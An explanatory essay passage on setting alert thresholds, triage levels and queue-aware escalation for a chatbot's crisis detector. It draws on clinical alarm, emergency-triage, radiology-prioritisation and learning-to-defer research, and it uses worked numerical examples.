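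Adjusting alarm limits may be safer than removing alarms. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026), a review, describes a US study in which staff changed the limits for heart and breathing rates by 15%. Alarms that required no action fell by 43%. The study reported no loss of safety, but it did not randomly assign patients, and a small study can easily miss a rise in rare emergencies.

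A trial in London should give more direct evidence on whether alerts help. According to its protocol, *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* (2025), 200 patients on two surgical wards will wear continuous monitors, but only half will be in the group with alerts. The trial is too small to detect a difference in deaths.

### The best threshold for a detector and a reviewer together

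The best alarm threshold for a detector alone is usually not the best for the detector and a busy human together. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed settings such as flight decks and power-plant control rooms, where an automatic monitor alerts a person who then examines the evidence. They treated the machine and the person as two detectors in a row, each with its own threshold. Because the person has limited attention, extra alarms from the machine leave less time for each one and make the person's judgements less accurate.

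In the chatbot example, suppose reviewers act on 80% of real emergencies when 15% of alerts are real, and on 95% when 25% are real. Suppose also that this response rate rises in a straight line between those points and stays at 95% when more than 25% of alerts are real. The company has hired enough people to open every alert, so queues don't affect the result.

| Score threshold | Alerts a day | Real emergencies | Precision | Share of emergencies acted on | People helped |
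|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.61 | 530 | 81 | 15% | 80% | 65 |
| 2.70 | 425 | 79 | 19% | 85% | 67 |
| 2.84 | 300 | 75 | 25% | 95% | 71 |
| 3.00 | 204 | 69 | 34% | 95% | 66 |

Lowering the threshold from 2.84 to 2.61 flags about seven more emergencies a day, and reviewers act on five or six of them. But reviewers also overlook about 11 more of the 75 emergencies that the stricter threshold already flags. The company would hire about 17 more employees and help six fewer people a day. If it also counts the harm from false alarms at its cost ratio of 49, the loss is equivalent to about ten emergencies a day.

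The best threshold in the table is 2.84 because the assumed response rate stops improving at a precision of 25%. A different assumption would change the best threshold. The comparison between 530 and 300 alerts depends mainly on whether reviewers who open 530 act on more than 87% of the real emergencies. At 90%, they would help about 73 people, and the looser threshold would be better. No published study gives this rate for people who review chatbot conversations, so the company would have to measure it before deciding whether to hire.

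Hurried review can have the same effect even when reviewers still trust the alerts. If four reviewers had to review 530 alerts in the time they now spend on 300, they would have about 8.5 minutes for each conversation instead of 15. The backlog would disappear from the company's statistics, but the reviewers would help fewer people than before if faster reading lowered the share of emergencies they recognised from 95% to less than 87%.

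Some of the drop in response is reasonable, however. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out how a person should combine an alarm with other evidence. The person should start from the probability of danger given that the alarm has sounded, instead of the base rate, and adjust the amount of evidence needed before acting:

evidence needed = odds against an emergency / cost ratio for the action

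Here evidence means the likelihood ratio of the conversation's content, which is how likely that content is in an emergency divided by how likely it is otherwise. Suppose a reviewer deciding whether to contact the user considers a missed emergency ten times as bad as an unnecessary message. For a conversation picked at random, the odds against an emergency are 999 to 1, so the ratio would have to be about 100 to justify contact. After an alert with 15% precision, the odds are about 5.5 to 1 and the required ratio falls to 0.55. With 25% precision, it is 0.3.

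Both figures are below 1, so the reviewer should contact the user unless the conversation suggests that the user is safe. But the reviewer should need nearly twice as much evidence at the looser threshold, and so will dismiss more real emergencies even when fully alert. Training or encouragement can't remove this part of the loss. The formula also assumes that the reviewer's evidence is independent of the detector's, which is doubtful when both come from the same text. For example, a dark joke that triggers a false alarm may also mislead the reviewer.

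### Allowing for tiredness during a shift

Handling many cases may also make reviewers less accurate, whether or not the alerts were false. Research on learning to defer, in which a system learns which cases to pass to a human, has usually assumed that the human's accuracy stays constant. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a method that models the human's accuracy as depending on how many cases they have already handled.

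The model has two phases. Accuracy first rises as the person warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy after *n* cases = b + (m − b) / (1 + e^(k(n − h)))

Here *m* is the person's best accuracy, *b* the lowest level it falls to, *h* the number of cases at which it is halfway between them, and *k* the steepness of the fall. With one set of values from the paper, in a session of 100 cases, the person's accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at about 100% after five cases, and falls to about 85% after 38 cases and 73% after 60.

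FALCON assigns each new case to the person or the AI based on the case itself and how many cases the person has handled so far. Each case a person handles makes them slightly less accurate on every later one, so the system learns to save human attention for cases where it will help most. During training, a penalty that works much like the shadow price of a review slot rises whenever the system uses the person more than its budget allows.

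Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four older methods on image-classification tasks. The table shows each method's accuracy on one set of everyday images, averaged across every possible division of work between human and AI. Each method had already trained on the fatigue pattern in question.

| Simulated human | Best older method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays high | 78.8% | 79.6% |
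| Normal fatigue | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Rapid fatigue | 67.4% | 72.4% |

The advantage grew from about 1 percentage point to 5 as fatigue became more severe. On three other image sets, with a mixture of fatigue patterns, it was between 0.9 and 1.5 points. FALCON also did better than the older methods with a fatigue curve from real radiologists, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms.

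The tests used only simulated people, who made random errors, tired equally with every case, and didn't recover until the next session. A reviewer who opened 25 real emergencies would therefore tire exactly as much as one who opened 25 false alarms, so the model doesn't represent loss of trust. The method also counts all errors as equally bad, which would be a serious mistake when emergencies are rare and a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

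FALCON also has the AI answer when the simulated human is tired. The chatbot company has no such substitute, so if it withholds an alert from a tired reviewer, nobody checks the conversation.

The company can still use the basic idea by including the reviewer's response rate, *a*, in the rule for a fixed number of slots:

escalate when p × a × B − (1 − p) × C ≥ λ

Suppose reviewers act on 95% of real emergencies in the first half of a shift and 80% in the second. If the value of a review slot stays at 1.2 false-alarm costs, the probability threshold should rise from about 4.6% to 5.4% as they tire. This small adjustment wouldn't make tired reviewers more accurate. At 300 alerts a day, five or six people would lose their chance of help because of the drop in the second half. The company would probably gain more from shorter spells of reviewing, with other work in between, than from changing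 the threshold during the shift.

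## Sorting escalations into several levels of response

With a single threshold, the chatbot's reviewers spend the same 15 minutes on a conversation with a 5% chance of being an emergency as on one with a 90% chance. A threshold of 2.84 produces 300 alerts a day. Of these, 73 score 3.5 or more, and 50 of those are real emergencies. The other 227 alerts include only 25 emergencies. Another 2,066 conversations a day score between 2.0 and 2.84 and get no response, although 19 of those users are in danger.

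Triage replaces the yes-or-no decision about escalating with several levels of response that differ in speed and cost. The chatbot company could ask some users a follow-up question and show them a crisis line's details, which costs almost nothing. For others, it could arrange a human review, a message to a contact the user chose in advance (an option OpenAI already offers), a live transfer to a counsellor, or a visit from the emergency services. Over-triage means giving a case more urgency than it needs, and under-triage means giving it less.

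### A cost ratio for each boundary

The rule for a single threshold, 1 / (1 + cost ratio), also works for the boundary between two neighbouring levels, if the ratio compares only what the higher level adds:

cost ratio = added benefit in a real emergency / added harm in a false alarm

Suppose that showing crisis-line details and asking a follow-up question in a real emergency does as much good as avoiding 8 wasted reviews, because a few users will call. Doing the same for someone who is safe does a fiftieth of the harm of a wasted review. The ratio of benefit to harm is 8 / 0.02 = 400, so the threshold is 0.25%, which corresponds to a score of about 2.0.

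Human review has a total benefit of 98, but the details already provide 8 of that, so review adds 90. Each false alarm does a harm of 2, which makes the ratio of benefit to harm 45 instead of 49. If the details provided half the total benefit, the ratio for review would fall to 24.5 and its threshold would rise to 3.9%. About 325 conversations a day would then be worth a reviewer's time, compared with about 500, so an effective lower level of response can save as much work as a better detector.

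| Step up | Who decides | Cost ratio | Probability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| From no response to crisis-line details and a question | Detector | 400 | 0.25% |
| From details to human review | Detector | 45 | 2.2% |
| From closing the case to a message from the reviewer | Reviewer | 10 | 9% |
| From a message to a live transfer | Reviewer | 4 | 20% |
| From a live transfer to emergency services | Reviewer | 1 | 50% |

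The reviewer applies the last three thresholds after reading the conversation, when the probability is usually much higher or lower than the detector's estimate. The last ratio is low because the company considers a mistaken police visit as bad as 50 wasted reviews. If the police would add a benefit of 50 over a live transfer, the reviewer should send them only when an emergency is at least as likely as not.

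A message to a chosen contact has no fixed place in this order. A sister in the next room may help sooner than any counsellor could, but a violent partner may make things worse.

Some levels aren't worth having. Suppose the company considers reviewing some cases the next day, when it would mostly be too late. Compared with the details alone, this adds a benefit of 10 and a harm of 1, so it is worthwhile only above a probability of 9%. But an immediate review is better than the details alone above 2.2%, and better than a next-day review above 1.2%, so the next-day review is never the best choice. The ratio of benefit to harm has to fall at each step up the table, and the company should remove any level that breaks this pattern.

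More levels also give staff more boundaries to remember. The US guideline for sorting injured patients at the scene used to take ambulance crews through a series of steps, which proved too complex for the field. The 2021 version, which the American College of Surgeons publishes, has two main categories, red for high risk and yellow for moderate risk, each with a recommended destination.

### Errors in emergency-department triage

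More than 70% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, in which a nurse assigns each patient to one of five levels. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared these levels with the treatment patients later received in 5.3 million visits to Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in Northern California. Nurses under-triaged 3.3% of patients and over-triaged 28.9%.

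The 3.3% understates how often nurses under-triaged the patients who most urgently needed care, because most of the 5.3 million were never in danger. Nurses put only 65.9% of patients who needed critical treatment in the top two levels. They put 14% of patients who needed life-saving treatment within an hour in the lowest three.

Nurses put 61% of patients in the middle level, so the five levels separated patients much less than they were designed to. Under-triage, in which patients get a less urgent level than they need, was three times as common at some hospitals as at others. Black patients were 18% more likely than White patients to be under-triaged, after adjustment for other differences.

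Sax and colleagues judged the nurses' decisions in hindsight, and some patients may have become sicker after a reasonable decision. They also didn't measure whether the errors harmed anyone. A fifth version of the index came out in 2023, so these rates may no longer apply.

### Targets for trauma patients

Ambulance crews make a simpler choice, between a trauma centre and an ordinary hospital. The surgeons' college recommends that under-triage not exceed 5% and suggests that over-triage of up to 35% may be acceptable. The Dutch limit for under-triage is 10%. According to *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei*, no trauma system that covers all hospitals in its area meets these under-triage limits with acceptable over-triage.

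Ontario is a long way from them. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026) covers 281,268 adults injured there between 2009 and 2020. Of the 37,174 with severe injuries, 63.5% went first to a hospital that wasn't a trauma centre. Earlier research cited in the paper found that severely injured patients taken directly to a trauma centre are 30% less likely to die within 48 hours.

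Over-triage in Ontario was either 12.3% or 52.9%, depending on how it was measured. Trauma centres received 12.3% of patients with minor injuries, and 52.9% of the patients who arrived at trauma centres had only minor injuries. A paramedic might consider the first rate acceptable while a trauma surgeon complained about the second.

Under-triage has the same problem. In Sweden, *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team* counted 50 severely injured patients for whom hospitals had not called the full trauma team. They made up 4.8% of all patients who arrived without a full team, which would just meet the American target, but 53.8% of the severely injured. A chatbot company could similarly report a low rate by dividing missed emergencies by all unflagged conversations. At a threshold of 2.84, that rate is 0.03%, although the detector misses a quarter of the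 people in danger.

In 2015, Ontario changed its criteria for when paramedics should take patients to a trauma centre. Among other changes, the new criteria included patients with a milder loss of consciousness and lowered the threshold for anyone over 55. Under-triage fell immediately by 15.2%, but then rose by 2.4% a year over the next five years, which cancelled most of the improvement. Tillmann and colleagues conclude that such guidelines need continued monitoring.

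The patients triage misses often have injuries that look harmless. In Norway in 2023, hospitals received 254 of 1,060 very severely injured patients without a trauma team, and 38 of the 254 died, according to *The Norwegian national trauma registry*. All but one of the 38 had fallen from a low height, and 36 were over 64. Some would probably have died even with a trauma team, but the pattern suggests that a rule based on how dramatic an accident looks will miss frail people. A chatbot detector that relies on dramatic language could similarly miss someone who writes calmly about a plan.

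### Over-triage after bombings

The targets allow much more over-triage than under-triage, which makes sense if a false alarm costs only money. After a disaster, however, over-triage may lead to deaths because it takes resources from patients who need them more, as *Prehospital Trauma Care in Disasters and Other Mass Casualty Incidents* explains.

The best-known evidence comes from terrorist bombings. In *Terrorist bombings. Lessons learned from Belfast to Beirut*, Frykberg and Tepas (1988) reviewed 220 incidents with 3,357 casualties and linked over-triage to deaths among the critically injured. In *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings*, Frykberg (2002) argues that the right measure of medical care is critical mortality, the share of critically injured survivors who later die. After the 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut, 7 of the 112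 initial survivors (6%) died, but only 19 had been critically injured, so critical mortality was 37%.

Frykberg's figures cover five bombings with at least ten critically injured survivors. The share of hospital patients who weren't critically injured gives a rough measure of over-triage.

| Bombing | Survivors sent to hospital | Critically injured | Hospital patients not critically injured | Critical mortality |
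|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | 83 | 52 | 37% | 10% |
| Buenos Aires, 1994 | 41 | 14 | 66% | 29% |
| Bologna, 1980 | 181 | 48 | 73% | 23% |
| Beirut, 1983 | 86 | 19 | 78% | 37% |
| Paris, 1986 (11 bombs) | 205 | 40 | 80% | 18% |

Oklahoma City had both the lowest over-triage and the lowest mortality, but the pattern disappears without it. Paris had the most over-triage of the five and the second-lowest mortality. Each mortality percentage is also based on 4 to 11 deaths.

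The bombings differed in other ways that affect survival. Frykberg himself attributes the high mortality in Beirut to the force of the explosion and the collapse of the building, and six of the seven people who died there had waited more than six hours for rescue and treatment. Sending a patient without critical injuries to a hospital also isn't always a triage error, since a broken leg needs hospital treatment too. Over-triage can almost certainly kill when one surgeon faces 50 patients, but we can't tell from these figures how many deaths it causes.

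### Answering the highest scores first

Over-triage does less harm if responders take the most urgent cases first. In a priority queue, the score determines which cases enter and the order in which responders take them.

Crisis Text Line, a US charity that offers counselling by text message, has ranked its queue this way for years. Its founder, Nancy Lublin, told the Mack Institute that the queue works like a hospital emergency room, where a child with a sprained ankle might wait an hour while a gunshot victim is seen immediately. In an interview on Tri States Public Radio (2020), Lublin described three levels of help: an algorithm that ranks texters by severity, a volunteer with about 30 hours of training who answers them, and paid supervisors who watch every conversation.

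Counsellors originally read all the waiting messages and chose whom to answer. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Using Data to Help People in Distress Get Help Faster*, automatic ranking also shortened the wait for other texters. That is plausible, because counsellors who no longer read the whole queue can spend that time answering messages.

Crisis Text Line's first automatic system looked for 50 words, such as "die" and "cut". The charity's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* (2017) explains that the system gave priority to people who wrote that they weren't suicidal, because they had used the word "suicidal", and missed someone walking towards a bridge. The charity replaced the list with a model trained on counsellors' ratings of past conversations. In a test on more than 45,000 new conversations, false alarms fell by 52% and the miss rate by 13%. Because both errors fell, the detector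 itself had improved.

Crisis Text Line's later post *Detecting Crisis* reports that a newer model identified 86% of people at severe and imminent risk, and that the charity was "positioned" to answer 94% of high-risk texters within five minutes. The charity told Caring Magazine that high-risk texters waited an average of 39 seconds during a two-day, fourfold surge after an election.

These are the charity's own figures, and they are old. Its two posts also don't report how long low-ranked texters waited. If the model identified 86% of people at severe risk, about one in seven of them would have been ranked low, and it couldn't move them up later because it used only their opening messages.

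### Calculating the waits in a priority queue

The chatbot company can calculate both waits. Suppose reviewers always take alerts with scores of 3.5 or more first, but finish the case they are on before starting another. The mean wait for a class of alerts is then

wait = W₀ / ((1 − u) × (1 − v))

where *u* is the share of the reviewers' time that higher classes take up, and *v* is that share plus the class's own. W₀ is the chance that all reviewers are busy, multiplied by the handling time and divided by the number of reviewers. At 300 alerts a day it is 0.56 × 15 / 4, or 2.1 minutes. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, use a version for one radiologist that allows handling times to differ between classes.

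| Alerts a day | Everyone, in order of arrival | Top 73 alerts | Other alerts | Average emergency, with priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 minutes | 3 minutes | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 360 | 52 minutes | 4 minutes | 64 minutes | 25 minutes |

The average wait across all alerts stays the same, because reordering them doesn't add reviewing time. The benefit comes from giving the short waits to the people most likely to need them. This benefit is much larger at 360 alerts a day, but at that volume about 27 people in danger wait more than an hour on average, because their scores were only moderately high.

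### Who waits longer when others move up

Radiology departments use the same kind of queue. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 87 programs that look for a dangerous condition in medical images and move suspicious ones to the front of the radiologist's list. Thompson, Levine and colleagues at the FDA modelled the programs' effect on waiting times in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023). In one scenario, a single radiologist is busy 80% of the time and takes 10 minutes per image. One image in ten shows the disease, and the program finds 95% of those and wrongly flags 12% of the others.

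Without the program, images wait 40 minutes on average. With it, images that show the disease wait about 36 minutes less. Images it doesn't flag wait about 50 minutes, and these include one in 20 of those that show the disease. If the program flagged every image, it would save no time, because they would all have the same priority. It also saves little time in a quiet department, where the queue is short.

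Average waits can hide a few very long ones. In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) used data from a Hamburg hospital to simulate about a million chest X-rays. Their program ranked eight findings by urgency, with a collapsed lung first. The times below run from the X-ray to the finished report.

| Order of reading | Collapsed lung, average | Collapsed lung, longest | Normal X-ray, average |
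|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80 minutes | 890 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Program's ranking | 36 minutes | 1,178 minutes | 114 minutes |
| Ranking with a maximum wait | 39 minutes | 979 minutes | 114 minutes |

The program missed 18% of collapsed lungs, and some of those X-rays went to the back of the list. Lowering the thresholds so that it missed only 5% of each finding raised the longest time for a collapsed lung to 1,293 minutes, probably because the extra false alarms kept pushing the missed cases back. A simpler rule, which moved an X-ray to the front once it had waited for a set time, whatever its score, worked better. It added only 3 minutes to the average time for collapsed lungs and cut the longest by more than 3 hours.

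A ranking can also delay patients with urgent conditions that no program looks for. Mastrianni and colleagues, also at the FDA, simulated a queue of brain scans with one program for blocked arteries and another for bleeding under the brain's outer membrane. Patients with either condition waited less. But patients with a third emergency, bleeding around the brain, waited much longer than they would have without the software. When the researchers made the bleeding program set off more false alarms, these patients began to benefit, because it flagged some of their scans by mistake.

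A chatbot company that ranks its queue with a suicide detector could leave a user who describes violence at home waiting too long. To prevent this, it would need a detector for that danger too, or a maximum wait for everyone.

Both FDA models are calculations, and Mastrianni and colleagues acknowledge that no hospital has confirmed theirs for several programs at once. There is evidence that ranking can save time in practice. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review, cites a hospital deployment in which the median time to detect bleeding in the brain fell from 512 minutes to 19. That figure covers only the condition the program was looking for, so it doesn't show which patients waited longer.

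### A second check before human review

Levels can also save reviewers' time if an inexpensive check comes first. At a threshold of 2.0, the chatbot's detector flags 2,366 conversations a day, including 93 emergencies. Suppose a slower, more careful model reads only these and passes on 95% of the emergencies and 9% of the false alarms:

- emergencies: 93 × 0.95 = 89
- false alarms: 2,273 × 0.09 = 205

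Reviewers get about 293 cases a day, slightly fewer than the 300 they can handle, and 89 of them are real. A single threshold at the same workload gives them 75 real cases, so the second model finds 14 more people a day without another reviewer. The second model would be useless alone, because if it read all 100,000 conversations and wrongly passed 9% of the ordinary ones, it would send reviewers about 9,000 false alarms.

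The gain depends on the two checks making different mistakes. Both use the same text, so if the first wrongly flags the novelist's suicide scene, the second may well do the same. Suppose that 10% of the first check's false alarms are certain to be flagged by the second too, and that the second flags 9% of the rest, as before. Reviewers would then get 500 cases a day instead of 293. To return to about 300, the company would have to raise the first threshold and miss some emergencies it would otherwise catch.

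| False alarms that always fool both checks | First threshold needed | Emergencies reaching reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 89 |
| 10% | 2.26 | 85 |
| 20% | 2.41 | 82 |
| 50% | 2.64 | 76 |
| All | 2.83 | 71 |

The advantage over a single threshold disappears when both checks flag about two-thirds of the false alarms. Beyond that point the second check does harm, because it still discards 5% of the emergencies. Before relying on the second check, the company should test it on conversations the first check has flagged. A test on ordinary conversations would make it look far better than it is, since most of those are clearly harmless. The FDA's software for several triage programs makes a similar simplification by assuming the programs err independently.

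A second check that uses different information is less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes. The chatbot could ask the user directly about suicidal thoughts, for example. But an answer takes time, and someone who has taken an overdose may never send one. The company should therefore treat silence as a reason to escalate.

The second check delays help for everyone whose case goes through it, including people a single threshold would have caught. If the checks err independently, the two-stage system remains better at the company's cost ratio of 49 unless the delay reduces the benefit of a response by more than about 16%. If 20% of the false alarms get past both checks, the limit is about 9%. A five-minute wait for an answer probably reduces the benefit by less than that for most users, but it could reduce it by more for an overdose or a stroke. Thompson and colleagues cite stroke trials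 in which treatment 15 minutes sooner left 3.9% of patients less disabled.

The company can avoid most of this delay by sending conversations with scores of 3.5 or more straight to a reviewer. With the first threshold at 2.05, reviewers would still get about 293 cases a day. About 90 would be emergencies, and 50 of those would skip the second check.

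## Changing the threshold as the queue grows

The chatbot's four reviewers may all be free at 3 p.m. but have ten alerts waiting at 5 p.m. A fixed threshold treats a borderline conversation the same way at both times, even though reviewing it at 5 makes far more people wait. Raising the threshold as the queue grows takes this into account, but whether someone gets help then depends partly on when they write.

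### How one more alert delays the others

When all four reviewers are busy, together they finish a case every 3.75 minutes on average. If they open alerts in order of arrival, each added alert delays every later one by about 3.75 minutes until the queue clears.

Suppose five alerts are waiting and another joins them. At 300 alerts a day, a reviewer will be free again in about an hour and three quarters, and about 21 more alerts will arrive in that time. The added alert delays those later alerts by 80 minutes in total. It also makes another queue slightly more likely after this one clears, which adds about 27 minutes of delay under the assumptions of Erlang C.

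To turn this delay into a threshold, the company has to decide how much harm waiting does. Suppose a response loses a tenth of its benefit for every hour an alert waits. If a new alert would itself wait *w* hours, the rule becomes:

escalate when p × B × (1 − w/10) − (1 − p) × C ≥ cost of delaying later alerts

A quarter of the later alerts are emergencies, and each hour of delay to an emergency adds a loss of a tenth of 49, or 4.9 false-alarm costs. The expected loss from the 107 minutes of delay is therefore about 2.2. This figure replaces the fixed 1.2 for a review slot, so the company shouldn't count both.

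| State of the queue | Total delay to later alerts | Probability threshold | Score threshold | Alerts an hour at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four reviewers free | 10 minutes | 2.4% | 2.66 | 19 |
| One reviewer free | 27 minutes | 3.1% | 2.74 | 16 |
| All busy, none waiting | 40 minutes | 3.7% | 2.79 | 14 |
| 5 waiting | 107 minutes | 6.6% | 2.97 | 9 |
| 10 waiting | 174 minutes | 9.8% | 3.09 | 7 |
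| 20 waiting | 308 minutes | 16.7% | 3.26 | 5 |

The thresholds depend heavily on how much harm delay is assumed to cause. If a response lost half its benefit in the first hour, as it might after an overdose, the threshold with five alerts waiting would be about 29% instead of 6.6%. The table also assumes that later alerts keep arriving at the usual rate. A higher threshold would reduce that rate, so the table somewhat overstates the delay.

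Changing the threshold as the queue grows has a small benefit when alerts arrive at a steady average rate. Reviewers would open about 328 alerts a day instead of 300, because the threshold is lower when they are free, and the mean wait would fall from 10 minutes to 6. They would still reach about 75 emergencies a day. The total gain is equivalent to catching about one more emergency every two days.

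The rule helps more during a rush. In the evening, when the fixed threshold sends 17 alerts an hour to reviewers who can finish 16, about a dozen alerts, or roughly 45 minutes of work, would be waiting after six hours. With the thresholds in the table, the mean wait would settle at about 13 minutes, but the system would escalate 72 or 73 of every 100 emergencies instead of 75.

A priority queue has part of the same effect as raising the threshold. If reviewers always open the highest-scoring alert first, a borderline alert stays at the back and delays others mainly when a reviewer has just started on it. The company could then leave the threshold low and remove alerts that had waited too long to be useful. A rising threshold matters most when reviewers work in order of arrival, or when the chatbot has promised the user a human.

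### The KTH model

In October 2026, Saketos and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm published a model of this decision. It describes a language model that answers questions and can pass any of them to human experts, which machine-learning researchers call deferring. In each round, the system receives the number of questions already waiting for an expert and a measure of the language model's confidence in its answer. One way to measure confidence is to generate 20 answers to the same question and count how many agree.

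The system pays three kinds of cost. Each waiting question costs *c_hold* per round, each question sent to an expert costs *c_exp*, and each wrong answer from the language model costs *c_e*. If *h* is the chance that the model's answer is right and *b* is the number of questions waiting, the best policy is:

defer when c_e × (1 − h) > M(b)

The left side is the expected cost of a wrong answer. M(b), the marginal cost of deferral, is the expert's fee plus the expected rise in all future costs from adding one more question to the queue.

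In general a computer has to work out M(b) backwards from the last round. But in the last round itself, no later questions can be delayed, and the formula is simple. If the experts finish one question per round with probability *μ*, then

M(b) = c_exp + c_hold × ((b + 1) / μ − 1)

The fraction (b + 1) / μ is the average number of rounds the experts need to finish the new question and everything ahead of it. With the costs used in the paper's main experiments (1 for an error, 0.25 for an expert and 0.03 for waiting) and a 35% chance of finishing a question each round, the results are:

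| Questions waiting | Marginal cost of deferral | Defer if the chance of a right answer is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 35% |
| 7 | 0.91 | 9% |

An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected loss of 0.4. The system should send the question to an expert if the queue is empty, but use the model's answer if four questions are already waiting.

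Saketos and colleagues tested the rule on school mathematics, harder mathematics and medical exam questions, using small Qwen models. The system wasn't given the models' accuracy and had to learn it from the experts' answers, which it received only for the questions it deferred. In one test on the medical questions, the experts had a 20% chance of finishing a question each round. Algorithms that ignored the queue kept it full in 41% to 56% of rounds. The gap between their performance and that of a policy given the models' accuracy was more than 200 times the gap for the better of the team's two main queue-aware algorithms. When experts always finished before the next round, there was no queue and the queue-aware algorithms lost their advantage.

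In a simulation, a hundredfold increase in the penalty for waiting cut the average queue from 2.8 questions to 0.2, but it also cut the share of questions sent to experts from 50% to 23% and the share answered correctly from 91% to 81%. A company that sets this penalty too high will leave many users without help.

Confidence was also a poor guide on the medical questions. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger of two Qwen models was right only 79% of the time. One version of the team's algorithm treated the level of agreement as a true probability instead of learning from the experts' answers. Its excess cost was 20 to 65 times that of the best learning algorithm.

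Several of the model's assumptions are unsafe for emergencies. It assumes that the experts are always right. If they were right only 90% of the time, every threshold in the table would fall by 10 percentage points, and with seven questions waiting the system should defer nothing. The model also gives every waiting question the same penalty per round, so it treats someone who has taken an overdose the same as someone asking about insomnia. And when the queue is full, at eight questions in the main tests, the system can't defer anything. A crisis service would need to let the most urgent cases through even then.

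### When staffing changes during the day

The KTH model assumes that the experts' average speed stays constant, but real teams are larger at some hours than at others. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, studied social-media posts that an AI can keep, remove or send to reviewers. Their rule sends a post to a reviewer when

weight × harm per period × lifetime ≥ number of similar posts waiting

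Here, harm per period is the expected loss from leaving the decision to the AI, and lifetime is the number of periods during which people will view the post. The rule doesn't require a forecast of arrivals or staffing, because a growing queue is a sign that there are too few reviewers.

In one simulation, the number of reviewers alternated between nine and two. With the paper's default weight and a lifetime of 500 periods, the rule would admit a borderline post if at most five of its type were waiting, and a post of a usually harmless type only if at most one of its type was waiting. The rule's loss stayed close to that of an idealised benchmark. Policies that ignored the queue did much worse, even one that adjusted to every change in staffing and arrivals.

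A fixed threshold fails here because it admits too many posts when two reviewers are working and too few when there are nine. But Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers never make mistakes.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. Its system estimates how likely each fraud analyst is to judge a given case correctly. It then divides a batch of cases, such as a day's work, among the analysts to minimize the expected cost of errors while keeping each analyst within a personal limit. Without those limits, an analyst who was best at every case would get all of them. In tests with nine simulated analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%.

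That system doesn't penalize waiting, so handling a case at the end of the batch counts the same as handling it at the start. That suits a bank reviewing account applications better than it suits a crisis service. The limits can change from one batch to the next, which allows for holidays and sickness, but the system can't respond to a rush in the middle of a batch. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the available experts and their accuracy change with every case, but it doesn't include a queue either.

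Wu and colleagues' system comes closer to a changing threshold. It keeps a counter for each human or AI model, which rises when that agent gets more than its planned share of work and falls when it gets less. Before assigning the next task, the system subtracts a multiple of the counter from the agent's expected performance, so an agent with a heavy recent workload is less likely to be chosen. But the counter tracks each agent's long-run share of tasks, and would not reflect that an unusually difficult case had kept a reviewer busy for an hour.

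A chatbot company would need a model that combined a real queue, fallible reviewers and emergencies of different severity, but none of these papers has all three. The simplest substitute is probably a threshold that rises in two or three steps as alerts accumulate, such as 2.8 normally, 3.0 with five alerts waiting and 3.1 with ten. The company could test it on recorded data.

### How busy people decide what to pass on

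Human gatekeepers, such as family doctors and call-centre agents, face a similar choice between handling a case and referring it to a specialist. Shumsky and Pinker (2003), in *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services*, calculated the best referral rate for an organisation that can't see each case's difficulty or the gatekeeper's ability. They found that bonuses based only on referral rates don't always produce the best result, and that the organisation may also have to reward the number of customers served.

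The chatbot's reviewers are gatekeepers too, since they decide whether to involve a crisis counsellor or the police. Setting a target for the share of cases they refer would be risky, because they could meet it by referring the wrong people, and the company would see only that the percentage was right.

Shumsky and Pinker's model leaves out queue pressure. A 2013 model by Alizamir and colleagues includes it, letting a gatekeeper choose how many investigations to carry out before deciding whether to refer a customer. *Gatekeepers at Work* (Freeman, Savva and Scholtes, 2016) describes the gatekeeper in this model as often giving up some accuracy to get through customers faster, and so making more referral errors.

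Freeman and colleagues tested whether workload changes real decisions, using records of 16,355 births over five years at a large UK teaching hospital. Midwives there care for women in labour and decide with them whether to call a doctor. The researchers compared very quiet periods (0.39 patients per midwife) with very busy ones (1.90). They used statistical methods meant to account for women not receiving treatments at random.

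| Women in labour | Effect of a very busy period | Change in cost per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Labour began naturally | 28.8% less likely to have an epidural | −8.7% |
| Hospital induced labour | 14.2% more likely to have a doctor-led delivery | +2.6% |

These effects were about as large as those of leading medical risk factors. Busy midwives cut back on a time-consuming treatment for simpler cases and passed more of the complex cases to doctors.

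The second response is the opposite of the KTH rule, which reduces referrals when the specialists are busy. The midwives referred more patients because they themselves were busy. Reviewers with a long queue could do the same. Sending the police to a user may take less time than a long exchange of messages, and it moves the work to people whose queue the company can't see. The company should therefore check whether the share of cases its reviewers send to emergency services rises with the backlog.

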